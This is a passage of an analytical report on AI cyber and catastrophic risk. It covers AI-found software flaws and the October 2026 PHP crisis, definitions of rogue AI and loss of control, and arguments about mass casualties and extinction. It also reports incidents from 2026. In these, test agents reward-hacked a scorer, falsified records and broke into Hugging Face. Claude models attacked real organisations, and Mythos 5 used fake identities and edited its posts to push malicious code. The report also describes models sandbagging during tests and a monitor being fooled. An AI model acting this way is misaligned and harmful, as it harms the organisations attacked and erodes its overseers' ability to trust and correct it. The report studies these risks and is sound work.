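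Mythos Preview's results on curl, widely used and heavily audited software for transferring data, support that suspicion. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier tools had probably already found what Mythos would have found. This weakens the claim of a leap, but it also suggests that thorough searching can leave a program with few flaws that current AI can find, which is good for defenders.

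Most software has received far less attention. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported an early tally from Project Glasswing that listed 23,019 flaws, including 6,202 rated or suspected to be of high or critical severity. People had confirmed more than 1,500 of these as real and patched almost 100. The number of patches was low partly because the count was early and maintainers need time to check a report, write a fix and test it, but finding flaws had clearly outpaced repairing them.

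Epoch concluded that the capabilities are more than hype. It argued that if they became widely available, owners would have to patch their systems much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Epoch made this assessment in June, about five months before Kimi's weights became public.

### Black October

The largest practical test so far came in October 2026. Researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used on the servers of roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. According to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026), they could let an intruder take over a server and steal its data.

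OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the security firm Calif found one of the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, while another firm, Wiz, independently found both. A coalition of maintainers and security companies then spent two months preparing fixes and other protections before anything became public.

PHP's maintainers released fixes for the flaws on October 21, and dozens of websites around the world went offline briefly to install them. That day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had not seen anyone exploit the flaws. Five days later, the agency listed them as under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until October 29 to repair their systems (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*).

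The PHP flaws came amid a run of data leaks, break-ins and service disruptions that security workers named "Black October". Some of the incidents involved AI agents acting without authorisation rather than human attackers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*, describe growing worries that hackers with AI could disable large parts of the internet.

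A flaw in the software behind most websites could plausibly cause this kind of failure, yet Scribner reported the day after the disclosure that many organisations had avoided massive real-world harm. The two months of preparation probably helped a great deal. If criminals had found the flaws first, they could have used that time to exploit them. OpenAI believes its side found them first, but it can only say so "to our knowledge", since an attacker who had found them would have had good reason to keep quiet.

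Organisations also share the people who respond to attacks. One flaw in widely used software sends thousands of organisations to the same few specialist firms at once. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that the Israeli firm Sygnia reached full capacity on October 29, while handling breaches in Asia, Europe and the United States, and turned away as many victims that day as in the first six months of the year. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, reports that investigations at Palo Alto Networks that once needed one consultant now need teams of five to twenty. Staff at another firm spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work.

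Sygnia counted three times as many attacks as in October 2025, but EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) found other providers close to the previous year's level. These companies are also describing demand for their own services, so their accounts are weak evidence of how much attacks increased overall, though they are good evidence that some victims could not get help quickly.

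### A weakness in the mathematics

A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, is harder to repair than a flaw in PHP, which a patch can fix because the mistake is in one program. Banks, governments, phones and software updates all use the same few cryptographic algorithms, and even a correctly written program is vulnerable if the algorithm it uses is weak.

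On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms, withheld the methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Governments are already moving to newer "post-quantum" standards, which are unaffected. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, and it also saw no immediate threat.

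The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard online finance relies on, so the announcement doesn't mean the internet's encryption has collapsed. Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are while the details remain secret. The most worrying known fact is that two companies reached such results separately, because a third developer might do the same and tell nobody. An attacker could also store encrypted messages now and read them once a practical method appears, and later repairs would not protect those messages.

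### Whether attack or defence gains more

AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner. The owner has advantages such as access to the source code, the right to test the system openly and the power to remove a flaw for good. The attacker's main advantage is that they may need only one unrepaired machine. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit but had not sped up defence, though he thought this might be temporary. AI could eventually install urgent fixes on its own without interrupting a website.

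The benefit of faster patching depends on how quickly attackers can build an exploit. As a simplified example, suppose they need five days after a flaw becomes public. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, 89% are still open to attack when the exploit is ready. If they patch half every two days, only 18% are. But if AI also cuts the attackers' time to one day, the share rises to 71% even with the faster patching.

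Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) provides some of the most useful real-world figures. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of flaws made public each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during the year. Still, Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which raised the monthly average from about 11 to 18. Among flaws Google considered high-risk, the monthly rate quadrupled.

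So attackers used more flaws, even though they ignored nearly all the new ones. Google suspects that attackers use AI to study published fixes and work out how to attack anyone who has not installed them. If so, publishing more fixes also gives attackers more to work from. Google's figures do not show how many victims each flaw had, or whether anyone was hurt.

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company had caught with what it believes was an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

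In the long run, much depends on how many flaws are left. Two search teams can estimate this by comparing their lists, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If each team finds 100 flaws and 50 appear on both lists, the program probably has about 200. If only one appears on both, it may have 10,000, and fixing a few hundred will do little to hinder attackers. The estimate is usually too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Calif and Wiz both found the same PHP flaw, which weakly suggests that such flaws are scarce enough for searchers to overlap, but this is only one example. Programmers also keep adding flaws in new code, and AI now writes a great deal of that code.

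| What to measure | A sign that attackers are gaining | A sign that defenders are gaining | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit a published flaw, compared with time to patch | Exploits arrive sooner and patching does not speed up | Most machines have the patch before an exploit exists | PHP flaws under attack within five days (Lake) |
| Flaws exploited each month | The number rises | The number falls while disclosures rise | About 18, up from 11 in 2025 (Markovic) |
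| New flaws in heavily searched software | AI keeps finding serious ones | Searches come back almost empty | One minor flaw in curl (Epoch AI) |
| Outages at hospitals and utilities | They grow longer or more frequent | They grow shorter or rarer | Scattered reports only |

The last row matters most for deaths and has the least evidence. Tests on simulated networks cannot supply that evidence, because AISI has left networks with active defenders for later work.

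### One decisive event or many smaller ones

Cyberattacks could cause harm through one unmistakable disaster, such as a long national blackout, or through thousands of attacks that each look manageable. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls these patterns decisive and accumulative. Her main example of a decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

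As cyberattacks accumulate, a small rise in their frequency could suddenly overwhelm incident responders. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a country's security firms can handle 100 attacks at a time and that each takes 20 days. They can take on five new attacks a day. At four a day, most victims get help fairly soon. At six a day, the queue grows by one victim every day, and after three months about 90 organisations are waiting, even though no single attack has been worse than before.

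Bales develops a related idea, which he calls a polycrisis. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to make the total much greater than the sum of the parts, and that the result will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. By this he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as in extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. One example of harms interacting is a cyberattack on a water company that does more damage because AI-generated rumours about poisoned water are spreading at the same time.

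His scenario does not depend on a rogue superintelligence. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up, and that AI agents do not pursue limitless goals. Someone who finds a machine takeover far-fetched could therefore still take the polycrisis seriously.

The claim about interaction is the weak point, because harms can also offset one another. For example, a wave of minor attacks can frighten companies into fixing flaws that a worse attacker would have used later. Bales leaves aside the possibility that AI will help cyber defence more than attack, because he wants to examine the most severe scenarios. That is a reasonable way to identify a danger, and he claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate, but this approach can't establish how likely it is.

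Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk, in which damage builds up until a society can no longer recover, is hard to test because nobody knows how much damage that would take. Almost any bad trend can therefore look like a step towards collapse. Countries have recovered from wars that did far more damage than any cyberattack. The claim would be easier to test if it predicted that recovery from similar attacks takes longer each year, which governments could check by requiring hospitals and utilities to report their outages.

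There is reason to doubt that a cyberattack could cause a widespread power outage lasting weeks, because so many systems would have to fail together. Power companies use different equipment, staff can operate some of it by hand, and attackers would have to keep defeating repairs. But the PHP flaws and the cryptographic findings show that supposedly separate organisations can share a weakness for years without knowing it.

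The distinction also affects which harms the law covers, because California's threshold applies to single incidents. If AI helped a thousand unconnected criminals each attack a different hospital and kill one patient, the death toll would be twenty times the threshold of 50, but none of the attacks would meet it.

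## Rogue AI: what the term covers and how it could become lethal

In some of the Black October incidents, the intruder was an AI agent acting without authorisation. People call such agents "rogue", and also use the word for a superintelligence that seizes control of the planet. Agents of the first kind exist, but that alone is little evidence that the second kind is coming, so it helps to give them different names.

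### Four meanings of "rogue"

An agent oversteps its task when it does something nobody allowed to pursue a goal it was given. Stix and colleagues' *Loss of Control Playbook* mentions a coding agent that deleted an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without asking when the user had only told it to find the cheapest option.

An agent can also pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. It had also acquired the goal of collecting keys, so where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests.

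Loss of control describes people's situation, whatever the system is trying to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an active form, in which a system works against oversight, from a passive one, in which people hand over so many complex decisions that they can no longer supervise them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could lose control as AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and political influence.

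In a takeover, AI systems gain power over humanity as a whole and people cannot take it back. Every takeover involves loss of control, but people can also lose control without a takeover, as when a runaway system crashes a payment network. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, since, as Uuk and colleagues point out, safeguards may keep a misaligned system under control.

Rogue behaviour also differs from misuse and plain malfunction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks partly by whether someone intended the harm, and by whether the system succeeded at something people did not want or failed at something they did. In misuse, a person intends the harm and the system competently helps. In a plain malfunction, no person intends the harm and the system fails at its task. In rogue behaviour, no person intends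 the harm, but the system succeeds at something people did not want.

| Case | Invented example: an agent that schedules operations | Can staff stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain malfunction | It misreads a date and books two patients into one slot | Yes |
| Misuse | An intruder orders it to cancel urgent operations | Yes, once they notice |
| Overstepping | Told to shorten the waiting list, it removes patients without asking | Yes, once they notice |
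| A goal nobody gave | It learned in training to keep lists short, and hides referrals wherever it works | Yes, once they understand the cause |
| Loss of control | It has locked out the administrators and keeps cancelling operations | Not reliably |
| Takeover | Systems like it hold power over hospitals, grids and governments | No, and nobody else can either |

### Two hard cases

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "clear out the old records", and it deletes files that doctors still need. Uuk and colleagues borrow a scheme from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that distinguishes types of control. In this scheme, the agent was under explicit control, because it followed the order literally, but not under intention-based control, which requires a system to work out what the person probably wants. Literal obedience is unsafe because people rarely spell out everything they want a system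 to avoid.

A practical test is whether a careful employee would have checked before deleting the records. If so, the agent overstepped, though the manager shares the blame. One such mistake is little evidence of a hidden goal, but the same deletions after many differently worded instructions would be real evidence. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control much more broadly, to include a system that operates beyond its intended scope, which puts the lost records in the same category as a takeover.

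In the second case, a person tells an agent to cause harm. The agent can still count as rogue under the definition given by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. His 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise* calls an autonomous system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, he makes clear that this applies whether or not any human intends the outcome.

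His definition makes sense from the victims' point of view, since they face the same machine either way, but it is less useful for prevention. Checking customers' identities might stop the murderer, but it would not stop a system with a flawed goal. It is clearer to call the obedient agent a case of misuse, even if its developer had forbidden such uses. If the agent goes on to attack people its user never named, or carries on after the user tries to stop it, the additional harm is also rogue behaviour.

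### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to find out what researchers have in mind when they describe loss of control in detail. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. From these they derived three degrees:

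- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The damage stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they took from a 2011 US assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including engineered pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.
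- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in extinction.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the second and third degrees, so the deleted database counts only as a deviation. This helps prevent false alarms. They accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse, but nobody yet has a good way to tell which ones.

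The scheme is meant to combine severity (how many people suffer and how badly) with persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). But Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both, so their chart cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 was roughly that kind of disaster. It cost large American companies almost four times the threshold, although CrowdStrike soon withdrew the faulty update. If an AI agent had sent out that update on its own initiative, the cost would suggest bounded loss of control, but the quick withdrawal would suggest a deviation.

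### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues compare the "state of vulnerability" to a powder keg. It requires an advanced system to have both ability and access. Access includes the setting in which people use the system, the tools it can act through, and its permissions to use them.

People could create this state through a series of sensible-looking decisions. A hospital group might let an agent read records, then order supplies, then manage the electricity, because each step saves money and the previous one went well. Competitors would feel pressure to do the same. Alternatively, a capable system might exploit a security flaw to gain access nobody meant it to have.

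Misalignment could trigger a catastrophe, and so could what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", in which a system breaks down although nothing is wrong with its goals. Their example is a rare string of characters that made early GPT models explain the word "distribute" when users asked what the string meant. This fault was harmless, but nobody had foreseen it, and Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone could rule out every such fault in advance. Even a complete solution to misalignment would therefore leave some risk.

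Stix and colleagues conclude that, once society is in a state of vulnerability, most pathways eventually lead to loss of control. This is too strong, because they reach it by following the branches of a diagram without giving a probability for any branch. If the chance of a catastrophic fault were 1% every year, the chance of at least one over a century would be 63%. But if engineers halved the yearly chance each year, the total would never exceed about 2%. Most malfunctions would also not be the kind that leads to loss of control. An agent that controls a power grid and suddenly produces gibberish may cause a blackout, but it will not resist the engineers who switch it off.

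### The argument for mass casualties

Putting these pieces together gives an argument with five premises:

1. Some AI systems become capable enough to cause mass casualties.
2. Some of those systems have harmful aims or unsafe habits.
3. They gain the access they need.
4. People fail to notice or correct them in time.
5. The outcome kills many people or disables systems that lives depend on.

The best-known argument of this kind, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, reaches a stronger conclusion. As Thorstad presents it, Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to do so, and that well-aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He argues that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and that this will scale up until all of humanity is disempowered,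 which will be an existential catastrophe. Mass casualties don't require disempowering all of humanity, because a system can kill a great many people without controlling the survivors.

### Capability

Bengio supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a biological machine, so a computer could in principle learn as well as a person. The computer would then surpass people because it could run many copies of itself, pool what they learned and read much faster than any human. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* calls a "superhuman" system "superdangerous" if its abilities would make it a significant threat were it to have goals with catastrophic results. Those abilities include strategic reasoning and manipulating people.

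An AI that outperforms individual people might still be unable to overpower a society. A rogue system would face governments, armies and companies, along with all the other AI systems working for them. Bengio's argument shows that a dangerous machine could exist, but does little to establish whether it would overcome that opposition.

This objection is serious for takeover scenarios but weaker for mass-casualty ones, because an attacker can shut down a country's hospitals without defeating the country. Ransomware gangs have contributed to patients' deaths without being cleverer than the state. No one has yet shown that an AI system could keep essential services down long enough to kill many more people.

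### Harmful aims and unsafe habits

Bengio describes several ways in which a capable system could end up with a dangerous aim. Someone might give it one deliberately, which he considers the simplest route. Military or commercial competition might favour ever more autonomous systems until one emerged whose main goal was its own survival. Or the system might find a way to get its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation until they starved.

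His comparison with corporations is more familiar. Society wants companies to provide useful things, but that is hard to write into a rule, so society tells them to make a profit within the law. Some then pollute and pay the fine, or lobby to change the law. AI developers face the same difficulty, because training has to reward something they can measure. In one case Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head.

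The most disputed reason for the second premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals serve almost any final goal. Money, for example, can help someone cure a disease or win an election. Likewise, computing power could help an AI system pursue almost any long-term goal, and the system could do little to achieve that goal once somebody switched it off. It might therefore resist shutdown even without an instinct for survival.

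In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form, showing that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open. In a simplified example, an agent is equally likely to prefer any of ten outcomes, and nine of them require it to keep running. Nine goals in ten then give it a reason to avoid being switched off. But developers do not pick goals at random, so counting possible goals is a poor guide to the ones that training produces.

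Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this does much to support Carlsmith's argument. Money would help him achieve a lot, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires many AI agents to want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Slight misalignment does not imply this, since even an agent that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned.

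Thorstad also thinks the standard examples rely on primitive systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI told to cure cancer quickly that gives everybody tumours so it can run more trials. Bengio similarly suggests an AI told to fix climate change might design a virus to reduce the human population. Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, which rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons.

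That is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, unlike the machines in many early scenarios. It is much weaker evidence of how an agent would act. A system that can give the right answer may still act differently if its training rewarded it for finishing the task.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts very much, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If he is right, the theory is less informative about today's systems than about those that would be hardest to correct. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a more worried view, concluding after examining two objections that the argument for takeover risk at least deserves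 to be taken seriously.

Thorstad's objection weakens the argument for takeover most, but a system can be dangerous without seeking power. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists power-seeking as one of five misaligned motives, alongside self-preservation, bias in favour of AI, curiosity beyond what people have authorised, and sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval at the expense of truth. Sycophancy could be dangerous if, for example, an agent at a power station reported that a safety check went well because its supervisor hoped for that result.

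Some dangerous behaviours appear only when AI systems interact. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes automated agents that compete for energy or money so fast that they exhaust the supply before anyone can intervene, even though each agent might be doing what its owner asked.

The experimental evidence for the second premise is limited. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems from before mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", by which they mean that there is some evidence for it, with serious weaknesses, not that it is unlikely.

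### Access

Economic incentives support the third premise. An agent that needs approval for every action saves little labour, so companies have a steady reason to let it do more on its own. A system without a body could also act through people, and Bengio expects AI to become better at manipulating them than today's social media are.

The most dangerous facilities are the exception, because their owners have reasons to be much stricter than an ordinary company. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of safeguards in command systems. They added that this could change if armed forces made AI part of the decision or an AI system gained unauthorised access.

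The premise is doubtful for missiles but much easier to believe for hospital software, electricity trading or water treatment. These systems could do less damage, but many of them share suppliers. One widely used agent with the same flaw in every copy could have access to thousands of sites without breaking into any of them.

### Noticing in time

Catastrophes usually have smaller precursors. An agent that sometimes oversteps its task will probably be caught in a minor case first, and its owner can then restrict it or switch it off. This is the best reason to doubt the fourth premise, and people have made most other technologies safer in the same way.

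Low-stakes testing works less well if a system behaves differently when the stakes are higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) states that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that in experiments models have sometimes performed below their true ability during tests. A capable system with a harmful aim would have a reason to hide it, so its good behaviour in minor matters would be weaker evidence of safety than a successful test of a bridge or a drug. Accidents among fast-moving agents pose a different problem, because people may see them happening but have no time to react.

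Switching a system off may also cause harm once people depend on it. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues classify as bounded, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports can barely operate. People eventually regain control by taking the systems offline, but the AI resists and recovery is slow, so patients could die in the meantime.

### The missing last step

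Arguments about rogue AI tend to be detailed about how a system might acquire a bad goal but sketchy about how people would then die. Chin notes that even prominent warnings of extinction are comparatively vague, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat.

The complaint became more prominent in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. ABC News reports that Coxon himself found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismissed the arguments as science fiction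 that helps AI companies recruit.

Some vagueness about how a rogue AI would cause extinction is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a cleverer opponent will do. But that unpredictability is no reason to think extinction is likely, and a figure such as Hubinger's is hard to assess without some account of how it would happen.

The last step is much easier to explain for mass casualties short of extinction. An agent that disabled a power grid for long enough would kill people in the same way as a human attacker would.

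### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In the 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a small RAND team led by the scientist Michael Vermeer examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively qualify as an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

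| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle | What an AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | Even 12,000 warheads could not reach everyone or contaminate all farmland | The ability to launch the weapons |
| Engineered pathogens | Plausibly | Isolated communities would survive the first wave | Production, worldwide spread and a way to reach survivors |
| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move, if necessary towards the poles | Not applicable |
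| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in sufficient quantity | Industrial production on a huge scale, in spite of international monitoring | Control of chemical plants and long concealment |

Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He concludes that an AI could cause extinction only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, could persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and could keep operating after human society collapsed. He thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but he opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain danger.

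These findings are more reassuring about extinction than about mass death. Vermeer calls an AI-initiated nuclear war cataclysmic, and it could easily pass Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity. An AI that caused one would not need the goal of killing everyone or the ability to survive without people afterwards, so two of the four requirements would not apply. Concealment may also matter less if the harm happens quickly.

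Vermeer also says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. That conflicts with Stix and colleagues' view that a pure malfunction might trigger even strict loss of control. Vermeer is more convincing because, although a malfunction could black out a country, finding the last survivors in isolated communities would take a long and deliberate effort.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the team examined the wrong step. It says that killing a population is easy once somebody controls it, as past genocides have shown with simple technology. An AI that had already taken over could make some people kill others, and it would have no reason to hurry.

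This is a fair criticism of a study organised around weapons. The obstacles Vermeer describes matter because people would notice a vast chemical programme and try to stop it. After a takeover, they could no longer stop it. But the criticism assumes that the takeover has already happened, and Thorstad and other sceptics find that part of the argument least convincing.

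## What incidents and tests show about rogue behaviour

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations without permission. The best-documented cases happened during cybersecurity tests, where a developer asks a model to break into a practice target to learn how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands. These cases bear on four steps in the argument for lethal rogue AI: capability, disposition (harmful aims or unsafe habits), access, and people's failure to correct the system in time.

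### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was until July 21, when OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

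OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had instead shared an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

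By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. This is strong evidence of capability and access, since the agents got past working security at two technology companies.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to a combination of persistence and reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat and produce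 correct flags. The scorer did not check how they had got the flags, but the agents expected it to. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Because there was no such check, the attack did not improve their scores.

The evidence on agents' dispositions is mixed but mostly bad. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, recognising in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated because nobody had authorised the attack, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Training may have contributed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe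 and exploit their surroundings, and OpenAI found evidence that the training had inadvertently reinforced such behaviour.

People also missed several chances to correct the agents. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access. On June 27, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents then overloaded an internal service until it failed on July 4. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7, before the response leaders understood what the message board meant. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on July 20, a week after it ended.

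Many of the agents looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain small tests of this. The aim was nearly always to fool the automated scorer, not to hide from people. Staff failed to stop the agents in June because they misjudged a problem they could already see.

### Claude models on the open internet

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The tests had asked Claude to attack fictional targets and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

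Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

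Anthropic initially called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) took back much of that explanation. It disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran the model from points within the incident with clearer signs that this was not a simulation, it acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had first seemed, because in most reruns that model carried on.

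These incidents mainly support the step about disposition. Anthropic identifies two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, and regards both as more severe forms of behaviour it had already seen. The incidents are weak evidence about capability, since Claude used basic techniques against poorly protected systems. On correction, the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. One type of monitor Anthropic later tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other safeguards, including the filters on Claude Fable 5, would have blocked it.

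### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In late July, AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks and had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code and, when someone challenged it in public, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of a security alert on July 28, three days after the behaviour began.

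Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. Mythos 5's 21% rate is only a rough guide to its tendencies because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

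AISI then had researchers replay the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often justified attacks by asserting, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. If the model had attacked only because it misunderstood the situation, this correction should have lowered the rate.

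Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but also remarked more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the drop in attacks is due to better training or to the models recognising the test.

### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's list

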